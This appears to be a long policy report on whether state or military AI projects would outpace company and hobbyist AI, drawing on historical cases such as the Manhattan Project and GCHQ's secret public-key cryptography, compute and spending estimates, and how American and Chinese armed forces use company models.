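# Would military AI outpace civilian and home-made AI, and can such races be restrained internationally?

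## The kinds of AI project and the questions asked about them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that people do by thinking, such as translating a letter, writing a program or reading an X-ray. Companies, universities, armed forces and hobbyists all build it. Since the late 1990s, a small number of writers have asked what would happen if one of them built a system as capable as a person in every area, and whether a government or an army would do so before private developers. A related question, taken from the study of nuclear weapons, is whether rival states could agree to slow such work down and each check that the others had complied.

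By 2026 both questions had moved from speculation towards policy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A race here is a contest in which each side hurries because it fears the other will arrive first. The two races are linked because a company that hurries to beat its competitors also helps its country compete with a foreign rival, which gives the government a reason to let it hurry.

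### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. Some writing on security treats the two as synonyms, including *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the US Marine Corps University website. The difference matters for any claim about military advantage, because a state with AGI would have something like an enormous staff of tireless analysts and engineers, while a state with superintelligence might have plans and weapons that no human staff of any size could have produced.

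Mark Gubrud made early use of the term AGI in a 1997 paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He applied it to systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", from organising a mine to planning a battle. Most AI researchers got the term from a different source. Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that his former employee Shane Legg suggested it for a book title. Goertzel says he learned of Gubrud's earlier use only years later.

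The definition of AGI remains contested. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both models are old by now, so their totals are of less lasting interest than how uneven the scores were across abilities. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. The standard also leaves out the kind of specialised know-how that firms pay for, so a system could pass without being able to design a missile, or fail badly and still be very good at hacking.

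Other writers reject human ability as the standard for AGI. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, since people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to count or how to add them up. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful way. These objections weaken forecasts of when AGI will arrive more than they weaken comparisons between developers, because one can judge two developers by the same standard even if it is arbitrary. But they also mean that a race to AGI has no clear finishing line, so two governments could look at the same system and disagree about whether anyone had won.

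A change in official American usage has added to the confusion. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute and that, for now, the new term means the same as AI in existing federal law. According to the summary in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, that legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which presumably includes a program that recommends films. The president's science adviser has until late November 2026 to propose a new definition, which only Congress could enact. Until then, "Super Intelligence" in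 the title of an American document means AI in general, while "superintelligence", written as one word, keeps its older and much more demanding meaning.

A model is the trained program that a modern AI product runs on, and a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, often hundreds of billions of them, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some developers keep their weights private, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run.

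Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. For a language model a common rule of thumb is six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens thus needs about

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If one specialised chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, ten thousand of them would finish training the model in about 17 days, while a single chip would take some 475 years. At two bytes for each weight, the finished model fills 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training such a model therefore takes an organisation with a data centre, but others may be able to get it just by downloading or stealing a copy.

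### Who decides, who pays and who may know

Actual AI projects are often hard to classify as "military" or "private." It helps to ask who makes the important decisions, who funds the work, and who is allowed to know about it.

| Kind of project | Who decides | Who pays | Who may know |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-led | A government takes at least half of the important development and deployment decisions | Mostly the treasury | Anyone from the whole public to a few officials |
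| Military (a form of state-led project) | Armed forces or intelligence services, or others on their behalf | Mostly defence and intelligence budgets | Mostly people with security clearance |
| Independent | A company, university or private group | Investors, customers, donors, sometimes public grants | Whomever the owners choose to tell |
| Home-made (a form of independent project) | One person or a small group without a large data centre | Mostly the builders | Whomever the builders choose to tell |

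This report classes a project as military, civilian or home-made according to who makes its decisions. Funding is a poor guide by itself, since a defence ministry may pay for university research that the university directs and anyone can read. Secrecy is no better, because companies keep secrets too. Both still matter after a project is classified, because funding limits how large it can grow and secrecy limits who can notice a mistake.

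The threshold of one half is rough. The main decisions in a project are what to train, how much computing power to use, which safeguards to apply, who gets access and when to release the result. A regulator who can block a release controls one of these decisions, which alone does not make the project state-led. A government that controls only two might still control the most important ones, so applying the threshold requires judging the importance of the decisions as well as counting them.

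An army might adapt a model that a company trained for paying customers, training it further on classified documents and connecting it to the army's planning software, much as the Pentagon already uses company models. The original remains an independent project, and the adaptation is a separate, military one. If the army had also told the company what to train and what to withhold from the market, the whole project would be military, even if it ran under the company's name.

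A national laboratory run by a contractor is a state project, even though the contractor employs the staff. The University of California for decades operated Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The university employed the scientists, while the federal government owned the site, paid the bills, set the programme and controlled the secrets. An AI project run this way would be state-led, and military if it worked for the armed forces.

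A Chinese firm under party direction is harder to classify, because outsiders often cannot see who makes its decisions. Many Chinese companies have a Communist Party committee, and the state can influence them through licences, loans and appointments, but managers still make choices within the limits this sets. If party officials chose the training runs and release dates, the project would be state-led even if it had private shareholders. It is sensible to treat such a firm as independent until there is evidence about particular decisions, though its status could change quickly and quietly. An American firm under emergency orders would raise the same difficulty.

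A project is also home-made when a hobbyist downloads an open-weight model and spends a weekend adapting it on a home computer, because one person makes the decisions, pays for the electricity and is the only one who knows about it. "Home-made" describes who controls the project and implies very little about what the system can do. Most of the system's abilities come from the developer who paid for the original training, and how far the hobbyist can get depends heavily on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier.

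### Three questions that need separate answers

Discussions of military AI tend to mix up three questions: who would succeed first, whose success would be most dangerous, and whether anyone could slow the race. Readers can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others. For example, they may assume that armies must be ahead because they are dangerous, or that nobody can stop them because they are ahead.

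A hypothetical case shows why this fails. A company reaches AGI first, has outside inspectors and keeps the system away from weapons. A year later, an army in another country reaches AGI and connects its system to missile defences after hurried tests. The army is the greater danger even though the company came first. If both projects relied on very large data centres that foreign inspectors could have found and visited, their governments might have agreed beforehand on a slower pace, with verification, meaning a way for each party to check that the others comply. If the army's system instead ran on a few hundred ordinary computers in a basement, the order of arrival and the ranking of dangers would be the same, but the prospects for restraint would be much worse.

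The question of danger covers deliberate use, accidents, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the research organisation RAND, considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the rapid race itself. A state could start a crisis before anyone has built AGI if it wrongly believes its rival is about to succeed.

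### Early statements of the problem

Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) started from the hypothesis that software as capable as skilled people would design its own successors, causing change too fast for human deliberation or supervision. At the time, mostly futurists and a few philosophers discussed this idea. Some authors wanted regulation to slow the field down. Their opponents replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such rule, and pointed to the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman asked where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails.

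Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explain the reasoning about states in an extended abstract. They thought the decisive effect of AI would come from faster research. Its direct use in weapons worried them less, because a country slightly behind in drones can still deter attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. A lead here means the time a follower needs to match the leader's current abilities. If AI made research ten times faster (an illustrative figure), a developer with a six-month lead would complete five years' worth of ordinary progress before the follower's research sped up. That might be enough to disarm a nuclear rival safely, which no single new generation of weapons would normally allow.

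They therefore concluded that states that understood the prize, or feared a rival would win it, would push research forward and want government control over any system capable of setting off such an acceleration. A state might launch an "AI Manhattan Project", named after the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, to gain a few months or years of sole access. They cited the dates of the first five nuclear powers' first tests (1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964) as evidence that leads of this length occur.

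This argument holds if states take AI seriously early enough, and it does not forecast that governments will come first. The nuclear dates also measure only gaps between governments. No company was trying to build its own bomb in 1945, so the dates cannot show that a state would outrun a company. Gubrud, writing mainly about molecular manufacturing, had doubted that one state would gain a decisive lead even over other states, since the countries under threat would be hurrying to catch up.

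In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Brian Tomasik (2013) saw a "decent chance" that governments would build AGI first. His main reason was that AI threatens national security, and that the armed forces of powerful countries would have to be very naive to leave such research in private hands permanently. He expected the US military to eventually seize the work of a company such as Google or Facebook, unless it had already secretly overtaken that company. His first version, posted on the discussion site LessWrong as *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, rested on this national security argument. The later text, last revised in 2016, adds that the US government has a record of technical breakthroughs when it really tries, such as the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET (the forerunner of the internet). It also cites Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, for the view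 that governments could outspend any private company once they became serious.

He allowed three exceptions. AI might improve so abruptly that nobody in government foresaw it. Developers might stay hidden long enough, though better surveillance would make that harder. Or they might move to a country where no hostile government could take them over, unless other states joined together to prevent it.

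These arguments support different outcomes. Confiscation implies that a company builds the AI and a government then takes it, so the project becomes state-led late, perhaps only after the hardest technical work is done. Secret superiority implies that the government built the AI itself. Tomasik's most cautious wording, that governments would at least "partner closely with Google", would allow the project to stay independent, because a partner need not make half of the decisions. To judge in 2026 whether Tomasik was right, a reader first has to decide which of these outcomes he predicted.

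He also treated the question of which kind of project would probably arrive first separately from whether a race could be restrained. He thought hostility between states would encourage developers to skimp on safety, and saw a real possibility that a government project would be botched or tyrannical. Yet he thought a race between governments could easily be preferable to a "Wild West" race among a dozen private developers, for whom compromise might be impossible. Governments that recognised the problem could at least impose moratoria on private work, though they might refuse to. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point about this. Their consensus was that the American military would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to create it first.

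The historical argument is the weakest part of Tomasik's case. The Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET are famous successes, but they cannot show how often governments have led without a count of the inventions that companies, universities and lone engineers reached first.

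## How often secret or state research has run ahead of civilian research

Behind Tomasik's three examples stands a general argument for a military lead, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A state can spend more on a project than any company or university can.
2. A state can keep its results secret, so outsiders cannot copy them.
3. A state can attract the best people, or compel them in an emergency.
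4. Therefore a state that wants a technology will have it first.

Money and talent affect how fast a project moves. Secrecy mostly affects how long a lead lasts, though it also lets closed researchers read the open literature without sharing their own work. Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also requires that the state wants the technology early enough and knows what to buy. That premise is usually left unstated, but several historical cases depended on whether it held.

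### Counting inventions

A study from the Pivotal Research Fellowship, a training programme for AI safety researchers, provides the kind of count that Tomasik's examples lack. It uses researcher Bill Anderson-Samways's list of the equivalent of 27.5 important technologies since 1880. The list combines general-purpose technologies such as the computer, ambitious goals that scientists in a field set and reached, and technologies with both peaceful and military uses.

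Each technology gets a score between 0 and 1 for control by the US government. The threshold for control is half the important decisions, the same as for calling a project state-led. The laser (1960) scores 0, and the first synthetic poliovirus (2002) scores 1. The electronic computer (1943) scores a third because several groups built early computers under different arrangements.

| Technologies | Number | Under US government control | Share |
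|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| From war or cold war | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| From peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Costly (over $1 billion, scaled to today's economy) | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

The study found no clear decline in government control over time. Since AGI will probably be expensive, it also offers an adjusted estimate that counts each costly technology three times:

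(3 × 3 + 4.7) / (3 × 8 + 19.5) = 13.7 / 43.5 ≈ 31%.

The factor of three is a judgement, but it makes little difference, since ignoring the cheaper technologies altogether would still only give 38%. The small number of cases matters far more. If the government controls costly technologies with some fixed probability, and the eight on the list are a random sample, then 3 out of 8 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 76% for that probability. At 9%, three or more successes would occur about one time in forty, and at 76%, three or fewer would be just as rare. The data therefore fit a government that seldom controls expensive inventions about as well as one that usually does.

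The difference between war and peace is also less certain than it looks. Rounding the scores to whole cases and assigning the seven government successes at random gives the wartime group five or more of them about three times in ten. The comparison is also essentially between the years from the First World War to the end of the Cold War and all other years, so something else about that era could explain the difference. And governments fund their most expensive research during wars, so adding one bonus for war and another for cost would count some of the same evidence twice.

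The 28% must be lower than the share for all governments together, because it counts only control by the US government, while the list includes inventions made anywhere. The automobile of 1886 counts against government control, although it was a German invention that Washington had no chance of controlling. An invention controlled by the British or Soviet government would count against it too. The list also omits some obvious candidates, including CRISPR gene editing and the F-35 fighter.

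Whether an invention counts as private or state work also depends on when it is dated. The aeroplane counts as private because the Wright brothers did not work for the government, although armed forces later paid for and directed much of its development. By the same method, one could date AI to the first neural networks of the 1940s and 1950s and treat the race as already decided, but that would not help answer questions about AGI.

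Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025) have since shown how much these choices matter. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, they dropped the inventions made abroad and sorted 35 American ones into five classes. They called a project government-led if the government acquired the result and decided when development started and stopped. The government-led share was 23% for past AI systems, 40% for general-purpose technologies, 57% for technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, 63% for ambitious scientific goals and 78% for megaprojects. A simple statistical model that treats the five classes as equally informative gives 59%, about twice the earlier figure, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%.

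The megaproject figure covers projects that cost more than 0.1% of American GDP. For most of the past century, hardly anyone except a government could spend that much on one project, so the figure reflects who could pay then. It is a weak guide if companies can now pay as well.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney also showed their data to six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. On average, the group gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build the first system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone in the United States builds one by 2035. If such a project succeeded, they gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it. Multiplying the two averages gives about a 16% chance of an American military or intelligence project. The participants' final answers stayed close to their first ones, so these numbers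 mostly reflect what they believed before they saw the historical data.

### Secret leads in cryptography

Cryptography is a natural place to look for a secret lead over civilian research, because its professionals routinely work in secret and some of their dated papers have since been released. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, so armed forces had to produce, distribute and guard enormous quantities of key material. James Ellis worked on this problem at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

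Ellis got his idea from a wartime report by the American company Bell Telephone, which proposed a way to secure a call without sharing a secret beforehand. The person receiving the call would add noise to the line, drowning out the speaker for any eavesdropper, and then subtract it. In January 1970 Ellis proved that something similar was possible for written messages, but his proof used impossibly large tables. He admits in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that his number theory was too weak to find a practical version.

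Clifford Cocks found one almost four years later. In the scheme that Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, set out, the recipient picks two large prime numbers P and Q, multiplies them and sends the product N to the sender. The sender encrypts a message M as

C = M^N mod N,

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. With P = 5 and Q = 7, for example, N is 35 and the message 3 becomes 12. Anyone who knows P and Q can easily reverse the step, while an eavesdropper who knows only N has to find its factors, which is impractical if the primes are large enough. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described the method now called RSA after their initials. It computes M^e mod N for an exponent e that the recipient can choose, so Cocks's scheme is the special case in which e equals N.

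Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, developed a different method. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) gave an early version, and he later found a simpler one. In the simpler version, two people agree openly on a number x and a modulus q. One picks a secret number a and sends x^a mod q, and the other picks a secret number b and sends x^b mod q. Both can then compute x^(ab) mod q, which is their shared key. Williamson wrote this up internally in August 1976, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published practically the same method that November.

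The longest gap concerns differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers. An attacker has the cipher encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a known way, then studies how the results differ to learn about the key. Biham and Shamir (1990) presented this attack to the public in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. They applied it to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM developed around 1974 and the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles data in 16 rounds, and they broke an eight-round version in a few minutes on a personal computer.

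The full DES cipher resisted differential cryptanalysis much better than a random design would have. Biham and Shamir report in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that, shortly before the book went to press, Don Coppersmith of the IBM team disclosed that the team had known about the attack in 1974. Coppersmith later described the safeguards against it in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. They force an attacker to obtain more than 10¹⁵ bytes of chosen text. An encyclopaedia article in the SolarSPELL digital library cites the journalist Steven Levy for the claim that the NSA, the American counterpart of GCHQ, had asked IBM to keep quiet.

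| Idea | Known in secret | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | August 1976 or earlier | November 1976 | At least 3 months |
| Knapsack encryption (a rival scheme, later found weak) | Not anticipated at GCHQ | October 1977 | None |
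| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |

These dates support the premise about secrecy better than the one about talent. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to a usable method, and within a couple of years of Diffie and Hellman's first paper, academics had caught up and begun producing schemes the agency had not thought of. With DES, researchers at a private company found the attack themselves. The NSA may already have known about it, but the gap lasted because the company did not disclose it.

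GCHQ also gained little from its lead. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) argues that the agency had the mathematics but missed its significance. An army distributes keys down its chain of command, and soldiers rarely need to write securely to strangers, whereas businesses and private citizens do so constantly. Schneier overstates his case when he says the British never saw the method as a solution to key management, since Ellis's account begins with that problem. But the account does not mention digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message and which Diffie and Hellman introduced in 1976. According to Schneier, the first military device to use public-key cryptography came only in the 1980s, after academics had been writing about the technology for years.

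GCHQ kept secret until December 1997 that it had invented public-key cryptography first. *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reported that Diffie was ready to accept the claim of parallel invention. Anyone who compiled a list of inventions in 1990 would have credited public-key cryptography to universities alone. Counts like the one from the Pivotal fellowship therefore probably understate how often secret research has been ahead, especially recently, and nobody outside the secret programmes can say by how much.

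### The atomic bomb

Americans who want a state-led AI project usually cite the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and that a few months later the Secretary of Energy called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

The original Manhattan Project cost nearly $2 billion by the end of 1946, or about 0.3% of American GDP over the main war years. Levin and Maas, in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, estimate that annual spending peaked at about 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to some $80 billion a year for the American economry around 2020. No company would have spent that much, because only governments would buy an atomic bomb. The state hired firms such as DuPont, which might otherwise have competed with it, to build and run much of the plant on the army's orders.

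More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, and most of them did not know what they were making. Yet the project began only after the basic discovery was public, since German chemists had published their evidence for nuclear fission in January 1939. American physicists then stopped publishing on the subject. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had disappeared and warned Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb. Spies inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, later passed on details of the design, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans.

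Much of the talent at Los Alamos came because of the war. The army could assign drafted technicians there, but most of the leading scientists came because someone persuaded them, and many had fled Europe and feared a German bomb. A government that wanted the same commitment in peacetime would have to give people another reason to come.

Spending on the atomic bomb succeeded because by 1942 physicists had a fairly clear plan, which engineers could divide into separate tasks such as enriching uranium, working the metals and shaping the explosives. Levin and Maas argue that ten years earlier the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still had no bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known what to spend it on.

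From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued something close to what people now call AGI. Levin and Maas conclude that DARPA misjudged how near the goal was. The project was decades too early, even though the agency had the money, the authority and a military motive to pursue it.

### Microelectronics

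In microelectronics, private firms made the central inventions and the military was the essential early customer. Bell Telephone's laboratories invented the transistor in 1947, and engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild made the first integrated circuits in 1958 and 1959. Early chips were too expensive for most civilian products. In 1962 the US government bought nearly all the chips made in the country, largely for missiles and for the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft.

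By 1968 the government's share of chip purchases had fallen to a little over a third, even though it was still buying. Prices had dropped so far that makers of computers, and later of calculators and other consumer goods, bought chips in far greater numbers. Their purchases paid for the next, more expensive generation of factories, which made better and cheaper chips that attracted still more customers. Weapons programmes could not keep up, because they fix a design early, test it for years and then keep it in service for decades. In 1980 the Pentagon started a programme to close the gap between the chips in its weapons and those on the open market. In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry told the armed forces to prefer commercial standards to their own wherever they could.

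*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) calls the lack of state involvement in AI a departure from earlier technologies. This is a fair description if AI is compared with the atomic bomb, but AI differs little from chips in this respect, except that AI companies have depended much less on the military as a first customer.

### The conditions behind a secret lead

The state was most clearly ahead where it wanted something almost nobody else wanted yet. There was no market for atomic bombs, and in 1970 there were no online shops that needed to exchange keys with strangers. The underlying science was mature and mostly public, so the secret part could be fairly small. Cocks needed only one clever use of number theory. The bomb, though, needed a large secret organisation, which Americans accepted only because of a world war. Once outsiders had their own reasons to work on the same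 problem, the leads shrank or lost their value. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret longest, and the company that had found it helped to hide it.

AGI fits this pattern badly. Companies expect to earn a great deal from it, and thousands of people outside government already work on it, so a secret programme is much less likely to be the only one working on the problem. An intelligence agency might well know a particular technique years before anyone publishes it, as GCHQ did, such as a way to break into models or train them more cheaply. But that kind of lead would fall far short of having the best system overall.

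### When a large project could buy the result

A state could still overtake everyone else if AGI became the sort of problem the atomic bomb was in 1942, when enough theory was in place that a huge engineering effort could finish the job within a few years. Levin and Maas call this stage the "runway". Whether a field has reached it depends on the problem's "surface area", their term for how easily people can split the problem into parts and work on them at the same time. A problem that needs a series of deep insights, each building on the last, has a small surface area, so hiring ten times as many researchers will barely speed up the work.

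In 2020, they thought it most likely that AI was still approaching the runway and needed more basic research. They also took seriously the possibility that it was already there, because existing methods might reach AGI with only more computing power and data. They allowed that there might never be a runway, because a single cheap discovery could suddenly turn existing technology into AGI. An enormous budget would then give a state little advantage over whoever had the idea.

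To tell these cases apart, they propose watching for six things:

- researchers can list the sub-problems that remain, and solving them all would produce AGI;
- they can estimate how much performance improves with more computing power, data or training time;
- progress depends more on equipment, which money can buy, than on rare insight;
- several approaches to each bottleneck are available, so one failure does not stop the project;
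- experiments give quick results;
- well-informed companies and governments start to behave as if the goal were near.

The last sign is that laboratories suddenly attract far more money, or that governments become nationalistic about AI research or fund companies without explaining what the money is for. This sign is useful because outsiders can observe it even when the research is secret, but it is easy to misread. Investors may be funding profitable products that fall well short of AGI, and governments can be wrong, as DARPA was in 1983.

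In 2020 Levin and Maas took the fact that no AI laboratory received even billions of dollars a year as evidence that the runway was still some way off. They also believed that private funders effectively could not pay for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The largest technology companies now spend sums of that order on data centres, so neither point still holds. By Levin and Maas's test, the runway looks closer than it did. But the same spending undercuts the first premise of the case for a military lead, because on a runway the advantage goes to whoever can pay for the sprint, and companies can now do so as well as states. To pull ahead, a government would have to add something that companies cannot buy, such as the power to make rival firms pool their chips and researchers.

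## Who leads in 2026, and whether a government could take over

The United States had not used that power by early December 2026, and private developers remained well ahead in computers, money and people. The American and Chinese armed forces mostly adapt models that companies have built. A government could still gain the lead by taking control of a leading company rather than by outpacing it.

### Computers, money and researchers

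*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, covers about 500 large machines. Companies held about 40% of the total computing power in 2019 and about 80% by early 2025, leaving roughly a fifth for governments and universities. The largest known public machine, El Capitan, simulates nuclear explosions at a weapons laboratory in California. It had less than a quarter of the computing power of Colossus, the data centre built in Memphis by Elon Musk's company xAI.

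Pilz and colleagues relied mostly on public information, and their sample covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so it could easily miss a secret government machine. But if the sample is otherwise representative, the public sector would need secret machines with three times the combined computing power of its non-secret ones to match the private sector.

Spending is just as lopsided. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spend several hundred billion dollars a year on capital goods, mainly data centres. Even $300 billion, a low figure for recent years, would be about 22 times the Pentagon's request. The Pentagon could narrow that ratio by buying more drones, but this would not bring it closer to training a frontier model.

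One company can now raise in a day most of what a historic state project cost per year. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost the equivalent of about $100 billion a year in today's economy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

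AI researchers have moved to the companies that have the computers. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2024 found that 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada joined companies in 2022, while 20% stayed in universities. In 2011 the shares were about equal. A few hundred researchers might be enough for a government's core team, but it would need particular people, most of whom already work for a handful of companies.

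### What the American armed forces use

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's platform for using AI on unclassified work. It offers an adapted version of Google's Gemini, and in late August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok for Government. About 1.7 million of the department's 3 million staff use the platform, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*. They mostly use it for office work, such as drafting documents and researching suppliers.

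The Pentagon's classified networks also use company models, including in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps commanders combine intelligence and choose targets. Until 2026 the Pentagon relied on a single model on these networks, Anthropic's Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called this a mistake because the leading company changes every month or even every week. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports Michael's estimate that about 90% of the work had moved to other suppliers by September. Michael would have had less reason to worry about a supplier falling behind if the Pentagon had a better model of its own.

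The armed forces also use these products in combat operations. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after its talks with Anthropic had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to Adevărul, Al Jazeera reported that the military had also used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

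Officials often get less out of the same technology at work than at home. One told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much as four hours on government systems. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and it concerns the unclassified platform, GenAI.mil. Work there took longer because the official could not connect the model to other software, use it inside an email inbox or build agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own. A better model would not remove these limits. The Pentagon would have to change how its networks handle outside software, which takes time even when everyone agrees on the goal.

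Companies also cause delay by holding back their best systems. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed that his company had delayed its releases. An army that waits for a release therefore trails the developer, unless it arranges early access. If someone in the United States has an AI system far ahead of anything the public has seen, its owner is most likely a company.

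### What the Chinese armed forces buy

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its purchase notices, which gives outsiders an unusual view of what it lacks. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, and relatively few were the state-owned firms that build China's ships and missiles.

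*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, using 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were vendors with no declared state ownership. The big state-owned defence groups still won many of the contracts, so counting suppliers exaggerates the private share of the work. The count also ignores contract value, so a contract for a translation program counts as much as one for a command system.

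Published notices are a poor guide to the PLA's most sensitive projects, which it does not advertise. They also miss models the PLA gets for free. DeepSeek, a private Chinese company, releases the weights of its models, and PLA tenders in 2025 repeatedly named them. A military laboratory can download such a model and train it further on secret data without signing a contract with the developer.

Both armies thus depend on civilian models, but a Chinese developer could hardly refuse the party in public and then sue the defence ministry. Beijing could therefore turn an independent project into a state-led one faster and with less warning than Washington could.

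### Whether a secret programme could exist

A government might already have a better system and be keeping it secret. How plausible this is depends on how much equipment it would have to hide.

Consider a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest runs of 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, finishing in 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) takes

5 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 chips.

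The chips would cost over $4 billion at $30,000 each. They would draw about 200 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling and networking. That is three times the 65 megawatts reported for the NSA's large data centre in Utah.

A government could hide the chips more easily than the electricity supply. Manufacturers sell millions of chips a year, so a friendly cloud company could order 145,000 on the government's behalf without attracting much notice. But a site of this size needs its own substations and rows of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. The photographs would show only that a large computer exists, so the government could describe it as a machine for weapons simulation. It could also rent a closed-off hall inside a company's existing data centre.

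Beyond a single training run, a developer that wants to stay ahead also has to pay for experiments, failed runs and larger machines every year. If this cost $100 billion a year, as a modern Manhattan Project would, it would equal the American government's entire intelligence budget request for fiscal year 2025, including satellites and spies. An independent secret effort at the frontier would have to take most of that money without Congress or the agencies losing it noticing.

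Missing researchers might also reveal a secret government project. Georgy Flyorov inferred the American bomb project from physicists who had stopped publishing, but that inference would fail today because the leading AI companies already publish little about their best models. A better sign would be a group of well-known specialists leaving several companies within a few months without saying where they were going, which their former colleagues would notice at once. A government could avoid this by asking the researchers to stay in their jobs and work for it in secret, but the company would have to be involved.

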